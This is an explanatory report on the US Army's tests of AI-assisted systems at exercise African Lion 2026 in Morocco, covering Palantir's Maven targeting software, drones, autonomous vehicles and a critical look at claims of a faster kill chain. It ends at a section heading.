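# The US Army's tests of AI-powered systems at exercise African Lion 2026 in Morocco

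## The exercise and the systems tested

African Lion is a multinational military exercise that the United States and Morocco hold every year, mostly in southern Morocco. From 20 April to 8 May 2026, the US Army used the exercise to test artificial intelligence in the field. Soldiers used drones, drone interceptors, self-driving armed vehicles, a translation tool for radios, and software that helps a headquarters choose targets.

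In *AI warfare is here*, CBS News reported that the systems tested in the desert near Tan-Tan included a robot vehicle with a machine gun on its roof, drones carrying explosives, and a prototype quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) carrying a nine-millimeter rifle. Conventional artillery also fired during the exercise. Far to the north, several dozen staff in the joint operations center at Agadir directed the troops' movements. They used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines battlefield data and manages targets. Lt. Col. Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that staff had made one targeting decision in three minutes, which might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved that target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it.

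Some parts of the CBS report are better supported than others. Reporters could see the vehicles, drones and operations center for themselves. The three-minute figure comes from Leonguerrero, who had a stake in the result, since *'MC Hammer' radio delivers tactical edge that is too legit to quit* (Birk, 2026) lists him as chief of future operations, chief of fires and project manager for innovation. CBS News cited unnamed military and industry sources for its finding that people query Maven through Anthropic's language model Claude. Much of the other information about the tests comes from Army press officers or the companies that brought the equipment.

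### Who runs African Lion, and where

The exercise began in 2004 as joint training between the United States and Morocco, with command post drills and small tactical drills. It has since become the largest US-led exercise in Africa. Morocco suspended it in 2013 to protest a US proposal to have the UN mission in Western Sahara monitor human rights. Tunisia, Senegal and Ghana later joined Morocco as hosts, and all four took part in 2026. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which oversees US military operations on the continent, has overall responsibility for the exercise. Its commander is Gen. Dagvin Anderson of the US Air Force. The Southern European Task Force, Africa (SETAF-AF), a US Army headquarters in Italy, runs the exercise day to day with the Royal Moroccan Armed Forces.

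Sources disagree on whether African Lion 2026 was the 21st or 22nd edition. Africanews, in *Army exercises in Morocco focus on countering Sahel threats* (2026), and ADF, a magazine that AFRICOM publishes, called it the 22nd. SETAF-AF officials called it the 21st in interviews for *African Lion 2026*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. The 2024 edition was the 20th, so 22nd is more likely to be correct.

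African Lion 26 was much smaller than the 2025 exercise. The 2025 exercise drew 10,000 troops and more than 50 nations, according to *New capabilities on horizon for African Lion 2026* (Pirchner, 2025). The Moroccan military consultant Abdelhamid Harifi told Médias24 that the ground force was deliberately smaller in 2026 and that this was the most technically advanced edition held in Morocco (*African Lion 2026*, 2026). The same article attributed the absence of US special forces to tensions in the Middle East, although a US Special Forces Group did launch balloons off the Moroccan coast during the exercise.

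In December 2025, more than 250 planners, including company representatives, met in Agadir and considered placing an "experimentation and innovation hub" inside the live operations center, Pirchner reported. On 5 January 2026, SETAF-AF opened an Advanced Capabilities Directorate to run the technology tests. Lt. Col. Nicholas Dubaz, who heads its innovation division, told AFCEA that one reason for going to Morocco was its room to maneuver, open airspace and free radio frequencies, while training ranges in the United States and Europe are congested. A second office, the Global Tactical Edge Acquisition Directorate (G-TEAD), places Army buyers with field commands to speed up purchases, and it brought eight systems it had chosen.

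The official dates cover the whole exercise, and the national parts did not match them exactly. Mallett (2026) reported in *Roaring into action* that Tunisia started first, on 13 April. Tunisia held its closing ceremony on 29 April. Classes in Agadir ran from 20 to 30 April. Morocco's opening ceremony was on 27 April, and the field events that followed ended on 8 May at Cap Draa, a coastal training area near Tan-Tan.

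### Why the counts differ

The Army usually gives a total of more than 5,600 soldiers and civilians across all four countries. About 5,000 of them were in Morocco, according to *US, Royal Moroccan Armed Forces launch African Lion 26 in Morocco* (Chase, 2026). ADF reported more than 500 in Tunisia, which leaves few for Ghana and Senegal. Africanews reported nearly 5,000 troops at Cap Draa alone, but that looks like the total for Morocco. Before the exercise, the US Air Force expected about 4,500 participants, according to Cornwall's *African Lion 26*. *Remains of US soldier who went missing in Morocco have been recovered*, a news report carried by Michigan Public, gave a total of more than 7,000, perhaps a figure left over from 2024, when about that many took part.

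The reported number of nations depends mostly on when the source was written. When planning ended, AFRICOM's *A shared burden* announced "over 30 nations", and Cornwall used the same number. By the opening ceremony, Army writers were using "more than 40". *Historic African Lion 26 concludes* (Birk, 2026) counted 28 African nations and 20 allies, 48 in total. That roughly matches the "close to 50 participating or observing nations" in *G-TEAD to test innovative deep attack and counterattack technology* (Hepburn, 2026), so the high totals probably include countries that only sent observers. The CBS report's figure of 30 partner nations probably comes from the planning stage.

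The number of companies shrank between the plan and the event. In February, *Inside how SETAF-AF will turn innovation into capability during African Lion 26* (Chase, 2026) announced more than 40 vendors: 10 for mission command (running operations from a headquarters), four for deep attack, 12 for defense and 15 for counterattack, 41 in all. Dubaz told AFCEA of 43 systems, rather than vendors, and warned that some would probably not turn up because their makers' priorities had changed. On the first official day, Hepburn counted 38 vendors across Morocco, Ghana and Senegal. Army accounts of the Moroccan part alone give "more than 30". ADF still reported more than 40 after the event, presumably from the February plan. CBS News wrote of "more than a dozen" contractors showing products alongside the troops, probably counting only those its reporters came across.

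### The final field exercise

Earlier editions ended in a conventional field training exercise. For 2026 the planners replaced it with a "command field exercise", in which the operations center and the troops at Cap Draa worked through the same scenarios with the new equipment. Dubaz described a plan with one day for each scenario: defense on 2 May, deep attack on 3 May, and counterattack on 4 May. In practice the scenarios overlapped, with the Army firing its main deep-strike weapon on 2 and 4 May. A closing demonstration for American and Moroccan generals took place on 8 May.

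In the defense scenario, soldiers had to notice warnings from a network of sensors and direct other systems against the threat. Sgt. Maj. Patrick Jeffrey of SETAF-AF, quoted by Birk, described layers of sensors and drone interceptors that slowed the attacking force before it reached friendly troops. One interceptor that soldiers learned to use in Morocco was the Bumblebee, a compact drone that attacks other small drones. *Innovation, readiness converge in African Lion 26 counter-UAS advancement training* (Roldan, 2026) follows soldiers of the 7th Engineer Brigade through three days of instruction on it. In a separate defensive mission, ULTRA, a self-driving vehicle from the Seattle company Overland AI, laid a belt of mines.

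Deep strike means hitting command posts and air defenses far behind the enemy's front. The deep-strike tests centered on the "launched effect", the Army's term for a small drone or munition launched from an aircraft, a ground launcher or even a balloon. Ames (2026), in *The U.S. Army’s PAE Fires Demonstrates Autonomy and One-to-Many Control with LRPM*, reported that the Army fired five Long Range Precision Munitions, two at once on 2 May and three at once on 4 May, with one person controlling several in flight. The weapon has a range of more than 290 kilometers. Janes, the defense publisher, added that these were its fifth to ninth test launches and that program office staff conducted them.

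A Special Forces Group launched six high-altitude balloons from an Army vessel in the Atlantic, according to *Micro High-Altitude Balloons Soar at African Lion 26* (2026), published by DVIDS, the US military's media service. The balloons fly at 60,000 feet or more. They have no engine or rudder, and steer by dropping or keeping ballast to reach a wind blowing in the right direction. The soldiers deliberately brought one down in the sea, and the other five came down on land up to 90 kilometers away. Naval News, in *U.S. Army Landing Craft Launches Drone-Dropping High-Altitude Balloons*, listed their payloads as radio relays, satellite communications equipment and drones, including one-way attack drones for strikes.

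For the counterattack, soldiers practiced breaching, which means opening a path through wire, ditches and mines under fire. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise* that one ULTRA vehicle gave covering fire with a machine gun while a second cleared coils of wire with an explosive charge as troops advanced on foot beside it. A photograph by Torres (2026) in *African Lion 26 counterattack lane validates emerging breach tactics with robotic systems* shows an unmanned ground vehicle launching an aerial strike. Much of the fighting power was still conventional. American infantry fired mortars, and in the large attack simulation that closed the Moroccan part of the exercise, Moroccan tanks and artillery advanced with support from seven newly delivered Apache helicopters.

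The 173rd Airborne Brigade did much of the testing on the ground. *US Soldiers test autonomous systems during African Lion 26 in Morocco* (Kamara, 2026) reports that the brigade's 1st Battalion, 503rd Infantry Regiment, had already trained with self-driving vehicles at Cap Draa on 30 April. *No One's Coming to Do it for Us* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes a Vice News film about the brigade's small workshop, the Bayonet Innovation Team, led by 1st Lt. Vincent Gasparri. Over eighteen months the team built its own FPV drones, which pilots fly using video from the drone's camera, and used some as live targets for rifles with sights from the company Smart Shooter. It also turned an Italian drone for mail deliveries in the Alps into one that carries 200 pounds of supplies or munitions. Soldiers of the 7th Engineer Brigade and Marines of the 2nd Combat Engineer Battalion also worked with the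 ULTRA vehicles. The Special Forces Group with the balloons was probably the 19th, which Chase had named in February along with the 207th Military Intelligence Brigade and the Army Test and Evaluation Command.

Two American soldiers died during the exercise in an accident unrelated to the tests. Michigan Public reported that 1st Lt. Kendrick Lamont Key Jr. and Spc. Mariyah Symone Collington fell from a cliff near Cap Draa during an off-duty hike on the evening of 2 May. Searchers found Key on 9 May and Collington on 12 May. The investigation was still open when the U.S. Army published *US Army recovers, identifies second Soldier near Cap Draa, Morocco* (2026).

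### What each system does, and who decides to fire

Dubaz told AFCEA that the planners looked for systems at levels six to eight of the nine-level technology readiness scale. Such systems are mature enough for soldiers to handle, but the Army has not yet committed to buying them. One exception is the Long Range Precision Munition, which Ames describes as a program of record, meaning that it already has an established place in the Army's plans.

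The term "AI-powered" fits only some of this equipment. In the table below, "AI" means software that interprets information, for example by ranking or translating it. An "autonomous function" is a task, such as driving, that the machine carries out without step-by-step control. Makers seldom say how much of it depends on machine learning. "Remote control" means that a person at a distance makes each decision, and "networking" means that the system only transfers data. "Not public" marks details missing from the accounts of the exercise by the Army, the makers and reporters. The table lists fewer than half of the 43 systems that the planners chose.

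| System and maker | Kind | Task | What the software does | Who decides to fire | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (Palantir) | AI | Combining battlefield data, managing targets | Finds patterns and ranks information, including possible targets | A person approved the target in the reported drill | CBS News |
| Claude (Anthropic), as part of Maven | AI (large language model) | Searching the data | Answers questions and summarizes in plain English | No firing role reported | CBS News |
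| ULTRA vehicle (Overland AI) | Autonomous driving, remote-controlled gun | Covering fire, clearing wire, laying mines | Finds its own way to a point that the operator picks | A person fires the gun; control of the wire-clearing charge is not public | CBS News, Military & Aerospace Electronics |
| Long Range Precision Munition (Anduril aircraft, government-designed payload) | Autonomous functions | Striking distant targets | Coordinates several munitions under one operator | "Semi-autonomous (optionally human-on-the-loop)"; the setting used in Morocco is not public | Ames |
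| High-altitude balloons with Stratos Dark Wing (Mach Industries) | Networking and strike; any AI is not public | Surveillance, radio relay, releasing drones | Not public | Soldiers controlled the system; how the drones found their targets is not public | DVIDS, Naval News |
| Terminus Fire Control Module (Kraken Kinetics) | Not public | Fire control, to judge by the name | Not public | Not public | Hepburn |
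| Ghost X drone (Anduril), C-100 quadcopter (Performance Drone Works), Nightmare (Nokturnal) | Not public | Deep attack or counterattack; exact roles not public | Not public | Not public | Hepburn |
| Bumblebee interceptor (maker not named) | Remote control; other functions not public | Stopping small drones; also scouting and strike | Lets one station control several drones | Not public | Roldan |
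| FPV attack drones (173rd Airborne Brigade) | Remote control | One-way attack | None reported | The pilot, as is usual with FPV drones | Small Wars Journal |
| Quadcopter with rifle (maker not named) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | CBS News |
| Guardian 1.5 turret (Moroccan workshops, Spanish sights) | Remote control | Machine gun on an armored carrier | Supports sighting and aiming | A soldier under armor | Médias24 |
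| Arabic-to-English translation (maker not named) | AI | Communication between allies | Translates in real time over radios | No weapon | Birk |
| MCHMR radio network (maker not named) | Networking | Feeding a shared map | Carries positions and video | No weapon | Birk |

One more system took part outside the field exercise, at a mock football match in the Agadir stadium on 5 May. Fortem Technologies' DroneHunter F700, a drone running Lockheed Martin's Sanctum software, caught a small intruding drone in a net. In *Contractors demonstrate new C-UAS tech for US-Moroccan CBRN training*, Roaten called the net projectile automated but did not say whether a person had to release it. Both companies told her they had modified their technology's performance for the demonstration, so the catch is weak evidence of how the drone and software would do against a real attack.

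Most of the empty cells in the table concern the weapons. There is a clear answer for the ULTRA's machine gun, but only a description of what the design allows for the longest-range munition. Hepburn (2026), in *G-TEAD validates deep-attack capabilities at African Lion 26*, named the Terminus module as one of the two products that G-TEAD itself assessed, but did not explain what it does.

Army writers often don't distinguish networking from AI. The radio network in the last row, the Mobile Ad Hoc Network–Cloud High Mobility Radio, gave the command a single route for bringing companies' data, from map positions to live video, into its own systems, which Leonguerrero told Birk it had lacked. In Morocco the network carried video from Moroccan WanderB drones to the coalition's operations centers, the first time a partner country's surveillance had gone straight onto it. People then watched the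 video, which doesn't require AI. *U.S., Morocco integrate Link-16 capability during African Lion 26 planning event*, a USAFE-AFAFRICA report, describes American officers trying out Link-16 with Morocco during the planning. Link-16 is an encrypted data link that also passes data, in its case between aircraft, ships and ground forces. The translation tool ran over the same radios as the drone video, but its software interpreted what it received, and Leonguerrero expected it to reduce the need for human translators.

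## The kill chain and the three-minute decision

The three-minute decision in Agadir was part of what soldiers call the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The figure is more impressive if it covers more of those steps.

### The six steps

The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* gives "kill chain" as the colloquial name for six steps in US doctrine: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The wording of the first four goes back to October 1996, when Gen. Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) says "engage" and "assess" were added later. CBS News used a narrower definition that ends when someone pulls the trigger, which leaves out "assess."

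The six steps belong to "dynamic targeting", which deals with targets that staff found or chose too late for the normal planning cycle. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), such targets still need confirmation, verification, validation and authorization, but in less time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the manual that all the services share, sets out what people do at each step without AI:

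1. Find. Aircrews, analysts or special forces detect something that could be a target. Staff then decide whether to pursue it, keep looking, drop it or put it on the no-strike list.
2. Fix. They point more sensors at it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is, and they estimate how long it will stay open to attack.
3. Track. Someone keeps watching it until the strike has had its effect. If they lose it, they will probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.
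4. Target. Operations staff check it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They choose a weapon, estimate the damage to people and things nearby, and make sure that friendly troops and aircraft are out of the way. Someone with the authority to do so then approves the strike.
5. Engage. Staff send the order to the unit with the weapon, which has to receive and understand it before firing. Checks on the target's identity continue in the meantime.
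6. Assess. Observers confirm whether the weapon hit and make a first estimate of the damage. After a confirmed miss, a commander may allow another strike.

The steps often overlap, and an aircraft with its own sensors and weapons can carry out most of them alone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the target step "can be time-consuming" because of its many requirements. Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing depend mainly on sensors and intelligence, while the target and engage steps take the most labor and decision-making. Software that sorts sensor data therefore helps most directly with the early steps, before the legal checks and approval in the target step.

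A howitzer target in the 4th Infantry Division normally passes through four groups of staff, according to Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025). A strike cell vets the target, largely by hand. A second cell manages the airspace and decides whether artillery is the right weapon, a third picks the artillery unit with the best position and the most ammunition, and a fourth directs the guns. Although the Army's computerized artillery data system entered service in 1995, Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes the firing process without Maven as manual, inefficient and open to error, from collecting the data to granting permission.

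### What the three minutes cover

"Five years ago, this might have taken two or three hours," Leonguerrero told CBS News. "We did it in three minutes." If that estimate is right, the process was 40 to 60 times faster in the drill. A person still approved the target and ordered the strike.

It is unclear when the three minutes began and ended. Leonguerrero spoke of a "rapid decision-making cycle", which suggests he meant the time from the target's appearance on the staff's screens to its approval. CBS News presented the figure as an example of a shorter kill chain, but the whole chain would start earlier, with the first detection, and end later, after the shot. CBS News did not report whether the artillery fired in that drill or hit anything.

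The figure also describes a single case, which may have been the fastest of the exercise. An average over all the targets, including the ones that went wrong, would be better evidence. The older time is even weaker evidence because "might have taken" is an estimate, probably from memory, and CBS News cited no timed drill from 2021 for comparison.

Other Army statements about the exercise don't settle any of this, because none of them includes a time. Leonguerrero told Chase in February, ten weeks before African Lion began, that the change was "most evident in the accelerated speed of decision-making". Jeffrey told Birk afterwards that the tests had "accelerated decision making and shortened the kill chain". 1st Lt. Ethan Burdette, who ran the 173rd Airborne Brigade's vehicle training, told Kamara that the systems helped soldiers make faster and better-informed decisions.

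The starting point matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a strike takes 150 minutes without AI: 120 to gather and match data, 20 to review the target and 10 to pass orders. If software did all the gathering and matching instantly, the chain would still take 30 minutes, making it five times faster, far short of 40 times. To finish in three minutes, the staff would have to review the target and pass orders in a tenth of the usual time. Even if passing orders took no time, the review would have to shrink from 20 minutes to three.

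A shorter review isn't necessarily less careful. Some of the 20 minutes may be spent waiting for the right officer or looking for a map, and software can cut that time without reducing the time for thought. Staff can also start the review while the sensors are still working. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders facing urgent targets to coordinate and decide as much as possible in advance. If the staff in Agadir knew the scenario and had cleared the firing area beforehand, the three minutes may have covered only the remaining work. In that case, some of the credit for the speed would belong to good staff work rather than the software.

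### Timings from other exercises

The Army reported similar speed-ups long before African Lion 26. At Project Convergence in Arizona in September 2020, officials said that AI had cut the time for a strike from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, a 60-fold speed-up. They measured from the collection of sensor data to the order to fire, according to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020). In one run, satellites photographed the range, and a program called Prometheus picked out targets from the images. Another program, FIRESTORM, recommended a long-range cannon. Operators approved the choice, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometers away.

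Even that comparison was generous, because officials were setting the slowest old times against the fastest new ones. Fox News gave the figures as "as much as 20 minutes" and "as little as 20-seconds in some cases". The time varied with network quality and the number of relays the data passed through. Roque (2020), who watched the demonstration for Janes, reported several misfires.

The XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. At the first, in December 2020, a "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, Brig. Gen. Cogbill of the corps told a conference covered by MeriTalk (2024). Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the setup: an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images, and the system passed the location to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. By 2024 the same pass took less than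 a minute.

These exercises took place only months before the "five years ago" in Leonguerrero's comparison. An officer looking back to that time could truthfully have given a figure of 20 seconds, 20 minutes or 12 hours, depending on the exercise and what was timed. Two or three hours is one of several believable baselines.

Since 2025 most of the published timings have come from Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which is meant to replace the Army's separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace. It is a different program from the one in Agadir, although Palantir designed part of it. The 4th Infantry Division has tested it in Colorado in a series called Ivy Sting.

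The first, in September 2025, used one howitzer. Soldiers hit one target with the 1995 artillery system and one with its planned replacement. Breaking Defense reported that during a practice run a few days earlier, users had spent more than two hours troubleshooting the old system because of a problem with the way it counts days. With the new system, the crew was online before it had finished digging the gun in. The two-hour delay is a poor baseline for the old system's usual performance because a date error caused it.

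By Ivy Sting 2, in November, the division had three guns. Lt. Col. Dana Lafarier, the artillery battalion's commander, said all three could be ready to fire in about ten minutes or less, according to the transcript in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). If guns in Morocco needed nearly that long, they were probably in position before the three minutes began, or else the three minutes ended when the order went out.

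The figure closest to a decision time comes from Ivy Sting 3, in December. Before a strike, staff must check that the airspace is clear, soldiers on the ground are safe and the weapon is ready, which could take up to 20 minutes. Maj. Walt Ange, who leads the cell responsible, told The Washington Times (2025) that this had gone "from minutes to, right now, seconds". These checks are only one part of the target step. The division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives in that test, and the artillery software could not calculate some of the missions. One soldier called the test an "admin shoot", meaning an exercise that meets a formal requirement without much tactical realism.

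The 25th Infantry Division tests its own version of NGC2 in a series called Lightning Surge. At the second event, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, a forward observer sent a simulated target from a digital device to a shared map, leaders approved it "with a few clicks", and the mission went straight to a howitzer crew. The observer no longer had to radio the coordinates, but people still made the decision. Lockheed Martin's *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control* credits the fourth event with compressing the kill chain "from minutes to seconds". The company leads the team that supplies the system and has an obvious interest in that result.

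NGC2's hardest test so far was Project Convergence-Capstone 6 in California in July 2026. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) describes ten days with some 10,000 participants, 90 technologies and a dedicated opposing force. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), officials claimed a shorter kill chain and more targets handled in less time, but they published no times. The Army's most exact times come from small, orderly tests that were less like a war than this one. The division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, called the system "functional but not optimized". He told reporters that the shared view of friendly and enemy positions had really worked, letting his troops fire and move faster. Some soldiers had trouble with connections and overheating, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026).

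### Speed, accuracy and the number of targets

Speed is how long a staff takes to handle one target. It is easily confused with how many targets the staff can handle, and with accuracy, which is how often the staff chooses the right target and hits it.

A staff that takes three minutes per target and works on one at a time can handle 20 an hour. Probasco reports that the Army's goal for Maven is 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq War that had more than 2,000 staff. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The comparison with Iraq shows a saving in labor, but not that any single decision was faster or better.

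There are no published accuracy figures for African Lion 26. ADF Magazine's *African Lion 26 showcases high tech future warfare* (2026) quotes an interview on Moroccan television that credits the technologies with "reducing decision-making time and increasing targeting accuracy", with no number for either. In other exercises the targets were often easy. The inflatable tank at Scarlet Dragon stood in the open, and in a real war it would have been a decoy, so the algorithm's success would have wasted a missile. Before Ivy Sting 2, staff spent a week training the recognition software on the wrecked vehicles that the division uses for target practice. Ellis told reporters that the software then identified one of those wrecks as a tank. That was a fair test of whether the parts connect, but it showed little about whether the software could recognize an enemy vehicle it had never seen. Probasco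 found that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon series also noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed.

The value of speed depends on the target. It is high for a mobile rocket launcher, which fires and then drives away. Breaking Defense reported that one lesson the Army draws from Ukraine is that forces have to move within seven or eight minutes or come under fire. An enemy crew that followed this rule would leave well before a two-hour decision was made. A three-minute decision would leave four or five minutes for aiming and for the shell's flight. Delay would let the launcher escape and perhaps kill people the next time it fires. This case fits Army Secretary Dan Driscoll's view, quoted by Terrill, that the side that can sense, process and strike "the fastest, wins."

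It fits less well if the target is a command post in a building that civilians may have entered. The building will still be there in an hour, so a staff gains little by approving the strike in three minutes. Another 20 minutes would let a drone crew watch the doors, or let an analyst notice that the picture on the screen dates from the morning.

A slow decision can also endanger civilians. If staff look at the building once and then spend two hours on coordination, civilians can walk in after the last look. Civilians are probably safest when staff gather data quickly, take their time watching the target, and leave only a short gap between the final check and the shot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow for both fast and slow decisions. In a major war, a commander may accept more risk to civilians to destroy weapons of mass destruction quickly, while in a limited operation the same risk may call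 for slower and more detailed coordination. CBS News did not report what the target in the Agadir drill was supposed to be, so it is hard to judge whether it needed a decision in three minutes.

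## How Maven and a language model turn data into proposed targets

In a headquarters that uses Maven, the search for a target usually starts with a drone or satellite taking pictures. A network carries them to the headquarters, where software labels the objects in them and staff compare the labels with other reports. The officer who approves targets then sees a marked spot on a map and a list of weapons that could hit it. Staff can also use a language model to ask questions about the data in plain English. Accounts of African Lion 26 describe parts of this process but never follow one observation from start to finish, so most of the evidence on the later steps comes from Maven's use elsewhere.

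### From the drone to the shared map

The Moroccan WanderB drone is the clearest example of the early steps. Birk reported that its video went to a ground control station, then over the MCHMR radio network to the operations centers and other connected devices. In an ad hoc network like this one, each radio also relays its neighbors' messages, so units can move without depending on fixed towers.

After six days of development, the team also got live video into newer command software on the US military's unclassified network. Leonguerrero told Birk that this was a first for AFRICOM's area, and that the video would help staff identify targets and judge the damage after a strike. Six days is fast for military software, but Birk gave no figures for delay, picture quality or how often the video dropped out, so it is unclear how well the link worked. Late or blurred video makes the work harder for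 both analysts and image-recognition software.

The video was meant to feed the common operational picture, a shared map of friendly forces, enemies and events. Chase wrote before the exercise that Maven would help build this map from sensor data. Birk did not mention Maven, so it is unclear whether Maven's image recognition ran on the WanderB video or people just watched it. Maven and the video may also have been on different networks, since Maven works mainly on classified ones, though Airman 1st Class Caleb Hilton, an Air Force radio specialist, told Birk that the team was sending data across classification levels. Maven can also limit what each user sees by role and clearance, according to Probasco, so officers from two countries could share a map without sharing everything on it.

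The same radios carried the translation tool. A Moroccan soldier and an American sergeant demonstrated it to Army Secretary Driscoll on 1 May, and Hilton called it the first successful test of real-time Arabic-to-English translation on these systems. Leonguerrero said that the command had "validated" the tool, but Birk didn't report an error rate or how many sentences it translated. Speech translation software often transcribes speech before translating it, so a misheard word leads to a wrong translation. Moroccan Arabic is also very different from the standard Arabic of news broadcasts and official documents. A tool that does well with a soldier speaking carefully at a demonstration could do badly with a driver shouting into a radio. Birk mentioned only translation into English, although a conversation needs both directions.

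AFRICOM also tested a personnel tracker called Guardian, which is unrelated to the Moroccan gun turret of the same name. Staff scanned people's identity cards as they arrived in Agadir, which took less than 30 seconds per person (Roldan, 2026, *US tests personnel tracking tool during African Lion 26*). The tool is meant to replace spreadsheets and manual reports. Roldan described automated data collection but no AI, and scanning cards and counting people doesn't require any. A scan shows where someone was at that moment, so it is a poor substitute for a live position when staff need to keep soldiers out of the line of fire. Maj. Lisa Rousseau, one of the planners, said Guardian was not a finished product.

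### How Project Maven became a targeting system

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, before Palantir was involved, though CBS News described it as Palantir's creation. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes Project Maven, the government program, from the Maven Smart System, a software platform that came out of it. Much of the public history comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book on the project appeared in 2026.

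The project began because American drones filmed far more than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, wanted software to watch the footage first. One of his colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, who approved the project in April 2017, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book.

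Google supplied some of the early algorithms. Cukor also wanted the company to build what Manson calls a "Google Earth for war", a map on which an officer could click an object to get its coordinates. After Google employees protested in 2018, the company decided not to renew its contract, and Cukor took the idea to Palantir. Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyze the data as well as display it. It then spent about six months developing a pilot in competition with other companies, and the pilot grew into the Maven Smart System.

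The Pentagon publicly presented Maven as a tool for looking through drone video. Manson found that Maven's founders had wanted from the start to speed up the whole kill chain, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book. The XVIII Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find Russian forces and passed their locations to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", a term that avoided calling them targets. Kraus reports that the corps shared 70 of these points on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

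By late 2026 Maven was standard equipment across much of the US military. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March that it become a program of record by the end of September, which gives it stable long-term funding. The Army took over future contracts with Palantir and the Pentagon's AI office took over supervision, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report. The AI office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America. The contract runs through 2029, and its ceiling rose from $480 million in 2024 to about $1.3 billion in 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

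The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) linked the growth to the war with Iran. On 1 October, a new license opened the platform to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Coast Guard's latest modernization plan also includes Maven (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

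### From an image to a proposed target

Maven uses computer vision models to recognize objects in images. Developers train such a model on pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. One algorithm might need 10,000 such pictures, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The model learns which patterns of pixels go with each name. When it receives a new picture, it draws a box (yellow in Maven) around anything similar, adds a label such as "vehicle", and usually scores how closely it matches.

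Someone has to set the minimum score for a box to appear. Raising this threshold makes the model mark fewer rocks and sheds by mistake, but also makes it miss more real vehicles. No threshold avoids both errors unless the model separates vehicles from everything else perfectly.

The early Maven algorithms also had trouble with video because they examined every frame separately. If a video has 30 frames a second and the model finds a truck in 90% of them, the box around the truck disappears for about three frames every second. Manson told Hendrix that this flickering distracted the first operators in Somalia, who soon stopped using the software. Outlines were more useful than solid markers, which the operators disliked because they could hide whatever a person was carrying, perhaps a weapon.

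Maven then places the detection on a map with data from other sources. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources by 2024, according to CSIS, including radar, intercepted signals, satellite pictures and written documents. Staff used to collect this material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Cukor said they spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. That sounds more like an impression than a measurement, but it shows where he expected software to save time.

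Combining reports can strengthen the evidence for a target or only appear to. Suppose a drone detects a truck at a crossroads at 10:02, and at 10:05 a separate sensor picks up a radio of a type that rocket units use, 100 meters away. Together, the two reports are stronger evidence of a rocket unit than either is alone. But if the second report comes from an analyst who was watching the same drone video, both reports rest on a single observation. Both cases could look like two sources in agreement on the map.

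When a user selects a detected object, an algorithm proposes and ranks weapons and aircraft that could strike it. CSIS describes public demonstrations in which the user compares the time to strike, the distance and the fuel needed, then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said this process had previously taken eight or nine systems.

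There is much less public information on how Maven ranks the targets themselves. CBS News reported that Maven helps commanders decide what to target. The Washington Post reported that it generated and prioritized targets in the war with Iran, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Neither account explains why Maven ranks one target above another. The ranking could depend on military value, the certainty of the identification, how soon the target might move, or a mixture of these. The criteria matter because a busy staff will probably examine the top of the list first.

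A label also doesn't establish that something is a lawful target. The label "truck" means that the pixels resemble trucks in the training pictures. The picture may not show who owns the truck, what is in it or who lives next door. Analysts are supposed to check the labels, and Maven then passes the request up the chain of command for approval. According to Kraus, an officer described this checking to Manson as a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Such quick acceptance might reflect good labels or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

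### How often the labels are right

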